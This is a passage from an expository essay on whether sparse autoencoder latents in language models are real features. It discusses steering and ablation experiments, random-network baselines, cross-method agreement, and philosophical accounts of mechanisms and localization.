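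Makelov and colleagues traced the gap to the lengths of the vectors. The vectors for the answer were slightly longer, so representing them reduced the reconstruction error more. When they shrank these vectors, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated name. An SAE can therefore miss a variable the network uses if the same activations contain a slightly stronger one.

The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs regularly split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common. These latents were more alike across seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so repeated SAE runs would have provided some evidence for them. In a simplified model, Makelov and colleagues showed that an SAE with many such latents can have a lower loss than one with the two intended latents, whatever the amount of training data. The supervised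 dictionary made it possible to recognize the similarity across runs as probably false robustness, though Makelov and colleagues allow that a two-valued variable may not be the best sparse description of the network's state.

SAEs did better when tested on whether they could control the model. When Makelov and colleagues edited activations by exchanging just two latents, TopK SAEs trained on the task's own sentences came close to the supervised dictionary. The edits worked better when the researchers could choose any latents than when they chose latents by interpretation. SAEs trained on general web text did worse, which is another sign of how much the training data matter.

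The main weakness of supervised dictionaries is that people choose the variables. Makelov and colleagues based that choice on earlier experiments with the network, which is much safer than relying on intuition. But such experiments are laborious and exist for only a few simple tasks.

### How many methods are there?

Wade showed that twelve models of group selection shared assumptions, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent models would have been. Checks on SAE latents also share assumptions, so fewer of them are independent than a simple count would include.

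| Method | What it shares with an ordinary SAE | What it leaves out | What agreement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | Sparsity, fixed directions, chosen dictionary size | The need to reconstruct activations | A little, mainly that the network uses the direction |
| Transcoder | Sparsity, fixed directions, chosen dictionary size | The need to describe a single state | A little |
| Neurons | Fixed directions | A learned dictionary and its sparsity penalty | A lot, but only in feedforward blocks |
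| Weight decomposition | Sparsity, fixed directions | Activation reconstruction, the incentive to split | Potentially a lot, but researchers have found little agreement so far |
| Linear probe | Fixed directions, the same activations | Sparsity, dictionary size | A moderate amount for the direction, little for the boundary |
| Supervised dictionary | Fixed directions, the same activations | The sparsity penalty, an unlabeled search | A lot, for the few variables that researchers have tested |

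Every method in the table describes a feature by a fixed direction or a pair of them. If a network represents the days of the week along a curve, each method will still return directions, and some of those directions may agree. Agreement among all six methods therefore provides no more evidence for linearity than one method would. For doubts about sparsity, neurons, probes and supervised dictionaries are useful checks, while end-to-end SAEs, transcoders and weight decomposition add little to an ordinary SAE. Most studies also use similar collections of web text, so a regularity of that text could appear in all of them.

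The strongest agreement in the table is with neurons, but most of the SAEs in earlier sections cannot be tested this way. They describe the residual stream, which has no nonlinear units that could supply the boundaries. Their latents have to be compared with probes and supervised dictionaries, which cover only properties that somebody thought to label.

Nobody seems to have applied all the main methods to the same part of the same network and listed the features that every method recovers. The closest work is on the task with Mary and John. Cao and colleagues decomposed the weights of GPT-2 Small and found pieces in several of the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified, including one that responds to repeated names. But they interpreted the pieces with the known circuit in mind and did not compare them with Makelov and colleagues' vectors. The repeated name would be a good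 place to start the comparison, because the network uses it and SAEs mostly miss it.

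## Interventions on features and tests on random networks

Researchers know that GPT-2 uses the repeated name in the Mary and John task because removing that variable changed its answers. In an intervention like this, they change the activation and measure how the network's behavior changes. Agreement between dictionaries can't show that the network uses a pattern, since the pattern could appear in every dictionary even if the network didn't use it. But interventions can also mislead, as can the scores used to judge whether a latent is meaningful, so some researchers have run the same tests on untrained networks.

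### Why manipulation counts as evidence

Hacking (1997), in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, argues that the best reason to believe in things we cannot observe is that physicists use them as tools, "instruments not for thinking but for doing". According to the London Review of Books' review of his book *Representing and Intervening*, a friend's account of an experiment convinced him. The experiment looked for free quarks by changing the electric charge on a tiny niobium ball, which the experimenter sprayed with positrons to raise the charge and with electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". By the same reasoning, researchers who can reliably use a latent to make a language model write about coffee have some reason to believe in a coffee feature.

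Physicists can also manipulate things whose reality is less clear. A hole is a place in a crystal where an electron is missing, but it moves and responds to electric fields much as a positively charged particle would. The blog post *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010) describes a dispute about such cases. The philosopher Axel Gelfert argued that quasi-particles, including holes, pass Hacking's test even though they do not exist. Falkenberg replied that they are as real as the value of a share on the stock exchange. A share price has real effects and traders can move it, but it is a product of many trades rather than a separate thing. A direction in activation space could be real in this sense without being a component of the network.

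Reiner and Pierson (1995) object that Hacking's argument depends on inference to the best explanation, because we believe in electrons only if their existence best explains why the spraying works. If they are right, steering supports belief in a feature only when nothing else explains the effect equally well. According to *Making the unreal real*, philosophers have since added requirements beyond manipulation, including that we can count the entities. Features meet that requirement poorly because the number of latents usually depends on the dictionary size.

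Craver's mutual manipulability requires effects in both directions between a part and a behavior. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a roundworm that backs up when touched on the head. In a bottom-up experiment, a researcher stimulates or inhibits a part of the worm and checks whether its backing up changes. In a top-down experiment, the researcher makes the worm back up and checks whether the part's activity changes. Requiring both effects excludes background conditions. Stopping someone's heart would stop them from reading, but starting to read hardly affects the heart, so the heart is not part of the mechanism for reading.

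The bottom-up experiment on an SAE latent is to remove or amplify it. The top-down experiment is to give the network a task and check whether the latent becomes active.

Kistler explains that top-down experiments have a logical problem. Nobody can change what a whole mechanism does without also changing some of its parts, so the intervention is "fat-handed", which means it changes several variables at once. One proposed solution is to accept such an intervention if it directly changes at most one activity at each lower level. Kistler replies that mechanisms with several parts generally do not allow this. He concludes that these experiments directly reveal only causes and effects, and that researchers need further information to infer that one thing is part of another.

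Experiments on SAEs have difficulty isolating a single latent, whether they change the prompt or intervene on the activation. A new prompt changes the activity of many latents at once, so a latent becoming active during a task is little more than a correlation. Pushing the activation along one decoder direction also changes its component along every direction that overlaps with that one.

### How ablation and steering work

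Ablation removes a latent's contribution to the activation. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Run the network on a text as far as the SAE's layer, which gives an activation x.
2. Use the encoder to find how active the latent is, fᵢ.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution along its decoder direction dᵢ:

   x′ = x − fᵢ dᵢ

4. Run the remaining layers on x′ and compare the output with the original, for example by the probability of the next word.

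Subtracting from the original activation preserves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the SAE's errors do not affect the comparison.

Ablation takes an extra run of the network for every latent, which is slow when there are tens of thousands. Researchers therefore often use attribution, which estimates the effect of ablation from the slope of the output along the decoder direction. This works well if the output changes roughly in proportion to the latent. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Templeton and others at Anthropic found attribution predicted the effects of ablation much better than the latents' activations did. A strongly active latent may therefore have little effect on the output, even though researchers usually choose and name latents by their activations.

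Steering adds a chosen amount s of the latent's decoder direction, whether or not the latent was active:

x′ = x + s dᵢ

The network then generates text from the altered activations. A positive s should make the supposed feature more prominent, and a negative s should suppress it. The right size of s is hard to know in advance, since a small size may have no effect and a very large one produces gibberish.

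### Effects from overlapping directions

A steering effect does not show that the network uses the latent's direction as a unit. Suppose a later neuron reads the activation along a direction u, and both u and dᵢ have length one. Steering then changes the neuron's reading by

s (dᵢ · u) = s cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. A latent that is 20 degrees away from u has 94 percent of the effect of u itself. At 46 degrees, the loosest match that most seed studies accept, the effect is still 70 percent. Even a random direction in a 768-dimensional space typically has a similarity of about 0.036 with u, positive or negative, so a push of 100 along it changes the reading by about 3.6. Ablation has the same weakness, because subtracting fᵢ dᵢ also removes part of any direction that overlaps with dᵢ.

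Choosing the direction with the strongest effect doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one neuron reads the first coordinate of an activation, another reads the second, and the network outputs their sum. A push of length 1 along either axis raises the output by 1, but a push of the same length along the diagonal raises it by 1.414. The diagonal therefore has the strongest effect, even though neither neuron reads that direction.

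A more informative test would push along (0.707, −0.707), which is perpendicular to the diagonal. If a single neuron reads the diagonal, its reading stays the same, but if two neurons read the coordinates separately, one reading rises by 0.707 and the other falls by the same amount. The sum does not change in either case, so researchers would have to examine the neurons as well as the final output.

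### When a tennis latent produces soccer

Ronge and colleagues tested how reliably steering works on Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, with 32,768 latents each, and descriptions written by a language model. They counted a latent as representing a concept only if it responded to the concept in the input and changed the concept's role in the output. This requirement is close to Craver's mutual manipulability.

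Some latents did well. One in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee. Steering with others made the text sadder, more hypothetical or more like a list. Steering generally worked best in the middle layers. It tended to cause chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

Other latents changed the output in unexpected ways. The numbers in brackets in the table are steering coefficients, and a coefficient of zero leaves the network unchanged.

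| Description of the latent | Start of the text | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee (2) |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee (5), hot tea (6 and 8) |
| Mentions of tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer (1), tennis (2) |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin (2, 5 and 10) |

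Ronge and colleagues leave the cause of these results open, but overlapping directions could plausibly explain them. If the tennis latent points partly along a direction that all sports share, a small push could favor soccer before a larger one favors tennis. A simpler explanation is that almost any disturbance could turn baseball into soccer, since the sentence has many natural endings. Researchers could check this by pushing equally hard along random directions and counting how often the sport changes.

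The latent in the paper's title came from layer 29. Its description was "references to coffee", but it responded to the word fragment "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama used related words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent's triggers and effects are therefore consistent, and only the description is wrong. This is reasonable evidence that Llama uses information about the fragment, and it shows why a vehicle and its supposed content need separate tests.

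Ronge and colleagues also ran a test much like Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validation. Layer 18 had five latents with descriptions related to coffee, such as café culture or wine and coffee. For each latent, they chose ten terms that fitted its description better than the others, then measured how strongly all five latents responded. After they adjusted for differences in the latents' overall response strength, the intended latent had the strongest response on only two of the five lists. The descriptions could not reliably distinguish the latents, though the latents may differ in ways that the descriptions do not capture.

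Ronge and colleagues chose the examples by hand, so their study shows that these failures are easy to find, but not how common they are. They argue that for safety, being able to predict the effects of manipulating a latent matters more than knowing what it represents, much as doctors can use a drug without knowing every step of how it works. A latent that met this standard would be useful for controlling the network, but it could still be a poor guide to the network's parts.

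### Latents for reasoning, or for the word "wait"?

The coffee latents had fairly concrete meanings. Claims about abstract features are harder to test, because an abstract property usually occurs with particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined latents that seem to represent reasoning. The machine learning conference ICML lists the study under the title *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

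Researchers usually find such latents by comparing a model's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on other text. Ma and colleagues did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using six language models. In each combination, they kept the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text. But step-by-step solutions also use words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore" more often, so a latent for one of these words could easily be among the 100.

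To test this, they inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each latent into ordinary text. The insertions added no reasoning, so they should have had little effect on a latent that tracked reasoning. Yet between 45 and 90 percent of the latents in each combination became significantly more active.

The upper figure makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is because it includes small increases and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the study's main results, the share of latents with a large increase ranged from 23 to 66 percent.

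Ma and colleagues then tested 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted words. They asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each latent detected and to write two kinds of counterexample:

- Text without reasoning that still activated the latent to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text.
- Paraphrases of reasoning text that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to below a twentieth of that maximum.

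Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three examples of each kind. None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

This is strong evidence against the descriptions of these latents. It is weaker evidence against the idea that SAEs can represent abstract features, because the test may be too hard for any latent to pass. For example, a determined critic with ten attempts might find three odd cases even for a good coffee latent. Running the test on a feature that researchers already have good reason to accept would show whether any latent can pass. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning may involve many latents together, or have a form that single directions cannot capture.

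They also explain why an SAE might favor verbal cues. Suppose an activation has two parts, each with a typical length of 1. One is a cue, such as "wait", that always points in the same direction. The other is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads over 100 perpendicular directions, with a typical value of only 0.1 along each. In their model, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.5 reduces the size of every value by 0.25 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a value of 0.75, but typically only about one of the other 100 values remains nonzero. The sparse code therefore loses almost all of the reasoning, even though it was as strong as the cue in the original activation. The argument assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions, so better training would not remove the problem.

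A small steering experiment is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues amplified three of the top latents in Gemma 3 12B and tested the model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9 percent without steering to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent with the three latents. They describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but the drop to 13.6 percent is large. That drop doesn't show that the latent represents reasoning, since a strong push in an unhelpful direction could damage almost any ability.

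### Dictionaries with random directions

If the tests that researchers use to judge SAEs can recognize real features, then a dictionary with random directions should do badly on them. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted kinds of SAE to check this:

- In a frozen decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In a frozen encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
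- In a soft-frozen decoder SAE, each decoder direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random start has to stay at 0.8 or more.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 73,728 latents. For the causal test, they took a word such as "Paris" and replaced some of its latents' values with the values for "Tokyo". A good edit should change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. A separate training step chose which latents to replace. The score averages how often the intended fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same.

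| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| No reconstruction beyond the average, or an edit that changes nothing | 0 | About 0.5 |

The explained variance is for JumpReLU SAEs with about 160 active latents, and the editing scores are for BatchTopK SAEs. The last row follows from how the scores work, since an edit that changes nothing leaves every other fact intact but never changes the intended one, and so averages about 0.5.

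Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match the ordinary ones, and that passing current tests therefore does not establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen SAE matches on most tests, but its directions are not purely random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that training favors. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot despite the constraint.

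The fully frozen decoder is a better control. In causal editing, its gain over an edit that changes nothing was at most about half that of the ordinary SAE. Causal editing therefore detects something that ordinary SAEs learn, though a dictionary of random directions still produces some of the gain.

Concept detection is a less discriminating test. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best detected a labeled concept, such as the language of a text. With 225 active latents, the best latents in the frozen decoder SAE and the ordinary SAE both averaged 0.70 accuracy, against 0.50 for guessing. They suggest that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The frozen decoder SAE also has a trained encoder, so it can learn when to activate a latent even though the latent's direction is fixed.

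Interpretability scores, which measure how well a latent's description predicts the passages that activate it, did little better. They averaged 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for a soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues present these results as criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that designers compare every new SAE with the frozen versions, since a large improvement over them would be better evidence of learned features than a high score alone.

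### The dead salmon

Another way to check a test is to keep the SAE and replace the network it describes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. This was a warning about the statistics, because a dead salmon has no emotional responses to detect. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeming active by accident, then about 50 of every 50,000 will seem active.

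A network with random weights can serve the same purpose, since it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of these models. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents from passages that activated them. The language model then read passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether those words had activated the latent. The results below are for the largest Pythia model. An embedding is the vector that a network assigns to each token before its first layer.

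| Version of the network | What it still contains | Interpretability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Everything it learned | High |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | What the embeddings learned about each token | About as high |
| Random weights and random embeddings | A consistent vector for each token | About as high |
| Trained weights, with a new random vector every time a token appears | No consistent information about the tokens | Near chance |

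In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference with their one-layer model, so interpretability scores do sometimes differ between trained and random networks. They may be least informative for large networks, which people most want to understand.

The last row of the table is the closest parallel to the salmon, because the network's input is pure noise. The scores in that row did fall to around chance. So the scoring method does not score everything above chance, but it fails to distinguish structure the network learned from structure already in the text.

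A test provides evidence for a claim only to the extent that its result depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose half of a dictionary's latents reflect something the network learned, and 90 percent of those score high on a test. If 85 percent of the other latents also score high, a latent with a high score has a 51 percent chance of reflecting something learned, up from 50 percent. If only 20 percent of the others score high, the chance is 82 percent. The 90 percent figure is the same in both cases, so we could not tell how good the test is even from a perfect record on trained networks.

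According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of random networks. This makes sense because changing activations in a random network also affects its later layers. Steering distinguishes trained networks from random ones better if researchers predict the change in advance. Steering a random network would change its output, but it wouldn't produce fluent text about a predicted topic such as coffee. The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and compare it with explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes.

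### What random networks keep from their input

The comparison with a dead salmon is unfair to SAEs in one respect. The salmon's brain contained no information about the pictures, whereas a random network's activations contain a lot of information about the text. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Σ aᵢ vᵢ. If a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result is

W x = Σ aᵢ (W vᵢ)

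In a random network, the directions have changed, but the same few features are present with the same strengths. An SAE that finds a latent for a particular word in such a network may be describing the activations correctly, but that latent is not evidence of something the network learned.

Heap and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results. Another is that random networks make activations sparser. In a simplified experiment, they passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on its output. Even when the input was noise without any sparse features, the output was nearly as easy to represent with a sparse code as when the input had them. They leave open which explanation matters more.

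The latents from trained and random networks still differ in a way that interpretability scores don't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. The measure is only a rough guide to abstractness, since a latent that responds to many unrelated tokens would also have a wide spread. But it does distinguish trained networks from random ones, and it suggests that latents for single words need stronger evidence than others before anyone treats them as products of training.

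Stability across seeds also separates trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found a collapse in stable latents with a random GPT-2, which they call a dead salmon baseline. The collapse occurred over a wide range of similarity thresholds, so it did not depend on the usual value of 0.7. Many latents from the random network still had high interpretability scores, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

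This result supports seed stability as a test. It is somewhat surprising if random networks preserve the features of their input, since one might then expect an SAE to find the same word latents in every run. One possible reason it doesn't is that a random GPT-2 gives each of its roughly 50,000 tokens an unrelated vector, while the dictionary has only 16,384 latents. Each run would then have to leave out or combine many tokens, and different runs might do so differently. If so, a larger dictionary should make the latents of a random network more stable.

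The experiment also doesn't show which part of training makes latents stable. A fully random GPT-2 lacks both trained embeddings and trained layers, and trained embeddings alone may contain enough structure for different SAEs to learn the same latents. Heap and colleagues' version with trained embeddings and random layers would be a useful control. If most latents remained stable in that network, their stability would be evidence about the vocabulary, not about what the layers compute.

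## Features without a location in the network

Even if a latent reflects something the network learned, it may be hard to say where in the network its feature is. Parts of biological mechanisms are usually easier to locate. A sodium channel, for example, sits in the cell membrane, has a size and a shape, and ends where the surrounding fat molecules begin. A feature usually draws on most of the numbers in a layer, which thousands of other features also use. No place in the network therefore belongs to one feature alone, and it isn't obvious what would count as a feature's edge.

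### Decomposition and localization

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson explain why location matters by describing two steps scientists use to work out a mechanism. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler functions, and localization assigns each function to a component that performs it. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, skipped decomposition and assigned whole character traits to their own regions of the brain. Some psychologists have instead divided a task into stages without asking whether the brain has matching components. The two steps work better together, because discoveries about the components often force researchers to revise the list of functions.

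In the research on the Mary and John sentences, researchers first divided the task into functions, such as noticing the repeated name and copying the other one, and then found attention heads that perform them. With an SAE, researchers start with a list of candidate components and then look for functions to assign to them. Nothing in the SAE's training makes the list match the functions.

Bechtel and Richardson doubted that their two steps would succeed with connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's language models. Each unit in such a network does very little, and the network's behavior depends mostly on how the units connect. SAE researchers can reply that latents are better units than neurons, though a latent, unlike a neuron, has no location of its own in the network.

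It may not make sense to ask which coordinates of the residual stream hold a feature, because the answer depends on how we write the network down. A typical random direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream looks spread out, with about 95 coordinates accounting for half of its squared length, but a suitable rotation of the coordinates would put any chosen feature on a single one. If the weights that write to the stream and read from it are adjusted to match, along with the normalization steps, the rotated network has exactly the same outputs as the original.

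Feedforward neurons differ from residual stream dimensions because a rotation would change the outputs of their nonlinear functions. In the residual stream, the main kinds of location left are the layer and the position in the text.

### Functional parts without a compact place

Biology also has functional units without compact locations. *Parts as proxies* (2014) points out that functions in organisms do not always coincide with discrete structures, and that some may not follow the boundaries between parts at all. Its example is the fight-or-flight response, which seems to involve much of the body at once.

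Weiskopf makes the most developed case that such units can still explain something. He considers psychological models that have components and causal order but no simple counterpart in the brain. One such model, ALCOVE, explains how people classify a new object by comparing it with remembered examples. Its "attentional gate" makes color count more in one task and shape count more in another. The gate acts at a definite point in the model's sequence, but Weiskopf writes that "there need not be any such literal, localized place" in the brain for attention to have the same effect.

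He describes three ways in which a good model can depart from the system's physical organization:

- Reification treats something as a stable object when the system contains no such object. One model of reading comprehension has a limited supply of "activation", which stands for a mixture of neurotransmitter function, metabolism and wiring.
- Functional abstraction groups things by what they do, even if the groups cut across anatomical ones. The attentional gate is an example.
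- Fictionalization adds a component that everyone knows to be impossible. A model of object recognition called JIM synchronizes its cells through links of infinite speed.

Weiskopf concludes that these models explain without describing mechanisms. But Craver requires a model's components to be real components of the mechanism, and treats diagrams that fail this requirement as redescriptions or how-possibly models.

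Some mechanists reply that Weiskopf's examples are unfinished descriptions of mechanisms. In *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Povich supports this reply with a newer kind of brain scanning study. Researchers fit a psychological model to a person's behavior, calculate how a quantity in the model should change from trial to trial, and look for brain activity that changes in the same way. If they find it, the model's component seems to have a physical counterpart.

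Weiskopf accepts that this may happen in particular cases but sees no guarantee that it always will. Researchers have linked parts of SUSTAIN, a relative of ALCOVE, to the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. But each of those regions also does many other things, and the stored examples are probably spread widely over the cortex. Finding activity that tracks a variable, much like training a probe, shows that information about the variable is present, but not that a component's function is to represent it.

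This dispute takes a different form for language models, because researchers can read every activation. A decoder direction specifies exactly how much each coordinate contributes, so it is not a sketch with physical detail missing. But there still needs to be a reason to single out this pattern from all the overlapping ones.

Weiskopf's position therefore only partly supports treating SAE features as real parts. It removes the objection that a feature must be compact, but a functional part still needs what he calls a stable pattern of organization that performs the function the model assigns to it. An SAE latent could also be a reification in his sense, a convenient object that stands for several things the network does separately. Such a latent might still be useful for prediction, as "activation" is in the model of reading, but it would not be one of the network's parts.

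The post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* offers one way to choose between patterns, applying Simon's condition about the strength of interactions to systems spread out in space. A bank is still one organization when its branches are far apart, because its staff deal with one another more than with outsiders. A group of attention heads in different layers could form a unit in the same way.

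If the parts of a mechanism must act on one another, a single direction in the residual stream could not be a part. Layers add to the numbers in the stream, but those numbers interact only in the attention heads and feedforward blocks. By this standard, a feature looks more like a signal that components pass along than like a component.

### When different criteria give different boundaries

Wimsatt treats coinciding boundaries as the mark of an object, but he also studied systems that lack them, mainly in his 1974 paper *Complexity and Organization*. He compares a piece of granite with a fruit fly. We can divide granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity and get roughly the same grains each time. A fly's organs, cell types, physiological systems and developmental gradients each divide it differently. Wimsatt calls the granite descriptively simple and the fly descriptively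 complex.

His second kind of complexity concerns causes. A system is interactionally complex when important causes cross from one way of dividing it to another, so nobody can predict its behavior using only one division. Levins had made a related point about evolved systems, whose subsystems developed together and may not be separable at all. Training changes all of a language model's weights together, which is some reason to expect the same of language models.

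The evidence so far suggests that different methods divide language models into parts that only partly match. In the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, only a minority of latents matched a neuron, and weight decomposition agreed only modestly with an SAE on GPT-2. Decompositions that disagree may still each describe real parts of the model, just as a fly's muscle cells and organs are both real even though muscle cells occur in several organs.

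This defense could excuse any disagreement, so it needs a limit. In the fly, each way of dividing the body has independent support. Anatomists find the same organs by dissection and by imaging, and biologists can recognize a cell type by its shape, its proteins or the genes it uses. Defending SAE latents this way when they disagree with weight pieces would require comparable support for the latents from methods meant to find the same kind of unit. Methods that share the SAE's sparsity objective cannot provide much of that support.

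Wimsatt (1981) warns of a further mistake, a functional localization fallacy, in which we assign a larger system's function to a lower-level object because the object has such clear boundaries. He finds examples in neurophysiology, genetics and the social sciences, where the neuron, the gene or the individual may well be robust, but we are led "to hang too many boundaries and explanations on it". The psychologist Richard Gregory gave a well-known illustration. Removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but it does not follow that the resistor's function is to suppress howling.

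Ablating a latent can lead to the same error. Suppose that removing one latent stops a model from recognizing sarcasm. The latent might represent sarcasm, or it might represent quotation marks, which the rest of the network uses along with tone, topic and earlier sentences to recognize sarcasm. The ablation has the same result in both cases. A high reappearance rate makes the error more tempting, because the latent then seems real enough to have the function by itself. Robustness under retraining is evidence that a latent recurs, but it doesn't show how much of a behavior the latent explains.

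### What could serve as a feature's boundary

The table lists what might play the role of an object's edge for a feature.

| Possible boundary | What is inside | Does anything change sharply there? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | The numbers that contribute most to the direction | Not in the residual stream, where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary |
| Direction | A single line through activation space | Usually not, since effects weaken gradually as the angle grows |
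| Subspace | All combinations of several directions | Yes, for a component that reads only that subspace |
| Inputs | The texts that activate the latent | In the SAE, yes, but perhaps not in the network |
| Effects | The later components that respond to the feature | Possibly, if they ignore its neighbors |

A subspace has the clearest boundary of these. Each attention head in GPT-2 Small copies information from a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, while other subspaces determine which words it copies from. A change perpendicular to the first subspace doesn't affect the copied content, except slightly through normalization. The head's weights define this boundary, so identifying it doesn't require an SAE.

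But this boundary does not divide the subspace into features, because any 64 independent directions within it span it equally well. The boundary also exists only for that head. The feedforward neurons in the next block together probably read every dimension, so no dimension is outside the boundary for the layer as a whole. Gerasimov and colleagues' recurring subspaces are much larger, and nobody has shown that they match what any component reads.

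A single direction can have its own boundary if a later neuron's input weights point along it. That neuron doesn't respond to perpendicular changes, but it does respond to changes in directions between parallel and perpendicular. The boundary is therefore gradual, and we can locate it only by looking at the components that read from the direction.

The encoder's threshold draws a sharp boundary between inputs that activate a latent and inputs that don't, but the network may treat inputs on both sides the same way. Feature absorption is a known example of this mismatch. A "starts with S" latent can fail to activate on "short" even though the network still represents that the word starts with S.

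No candidate is enough alone, so a better test is whether several coincide. The inputs that activate the latent should be the ones on which the network uses the feature, and the direction used to detect the feature should also be the one through which the feature acts. This test would be the counterpart of Campbell's check on the edge of a table.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies of matched latents report both how many pairs have similar decoder directions and how many have similar effects on the output when removed. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs with similar effects rises from layer 6 to layer 11. This may be partly because fewer layers remain in which small differences can grow.

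A feature may also be real without having a boundary. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt applies robustness to properties and relations as well as to objects. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane is essential to the electrical pulse, and researchers can measure and change it in several ways, but it is a property of the cell, not a part. If an SAE feature is real in the same way, it would be wrong to call it a component, but researchers could still ask which components set its value and which respond to it. Craver's sodium channel, which is a part of the cell, would be a better comparison for an attention head or a neuron.

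### One dictionary for every layer

Most SAEs are trained on a single layer, so the layer looks like part of a feature's location. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tested this by training a single TopK SAE on residual stream activations from every layer of a network. They treated the activation at each layer as a separate training example, so a latent could be active at one layer, several or all. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because each layer adds to the stream and leaves the existing contents in place.

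Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. On a single prompt, however, a latent's activity was mostly confined to one layer. The same latent could be active at layer 3 for one token and layer 8 for another.

Lawson and colleagues measured the variance of the layer numbers where a latent was active, rather than relying on a count of layers per latent, because the count depends strongly on the threshold for calling a latent active. In the eight networks they studied, a typical latent's variance over many tokens was between 54 and 88 percent of the total for all latents together. This percentage would be zero if every latent were active at only one layer. On any one token, a latent's variance was about 1 to 10 percent of its variance over many tokens.

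The table converts these figures into layers for a network with 12 of them, assuming that activity is spread evenly over the layers.

| What is measured | Typical distance from the average layer |
|---|---|
| All latents together | 3.5 layers |
| One latent over many tokens | 2.5 to 3.2 layers |
| One latent on one token | 0.3 to 1 layer |

One explanation is that the network computes the same feature at different depths for different inputs. A single word may be enough to identify a text as French, or it may take several layers of processing the context. The feature would then be one variable without a fixed layer.

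Another possible explanation is that a direction stands for different things at different layers, and the SAE represents them all with one latent because this uses fewer latents. Comparing the texts that activate the latent at each layer could distinguish these explanations, which variance in layer numbers cannot do.

Another result suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to translate each layer's activations into terms closer to those of the last layer. They expected this to make latents more active across layers, but a latent's share of the total variance over many tokens fell to between 37 and 41 percent. We would expect this fall if some of the original spread came from unrelated uses of the same direction.

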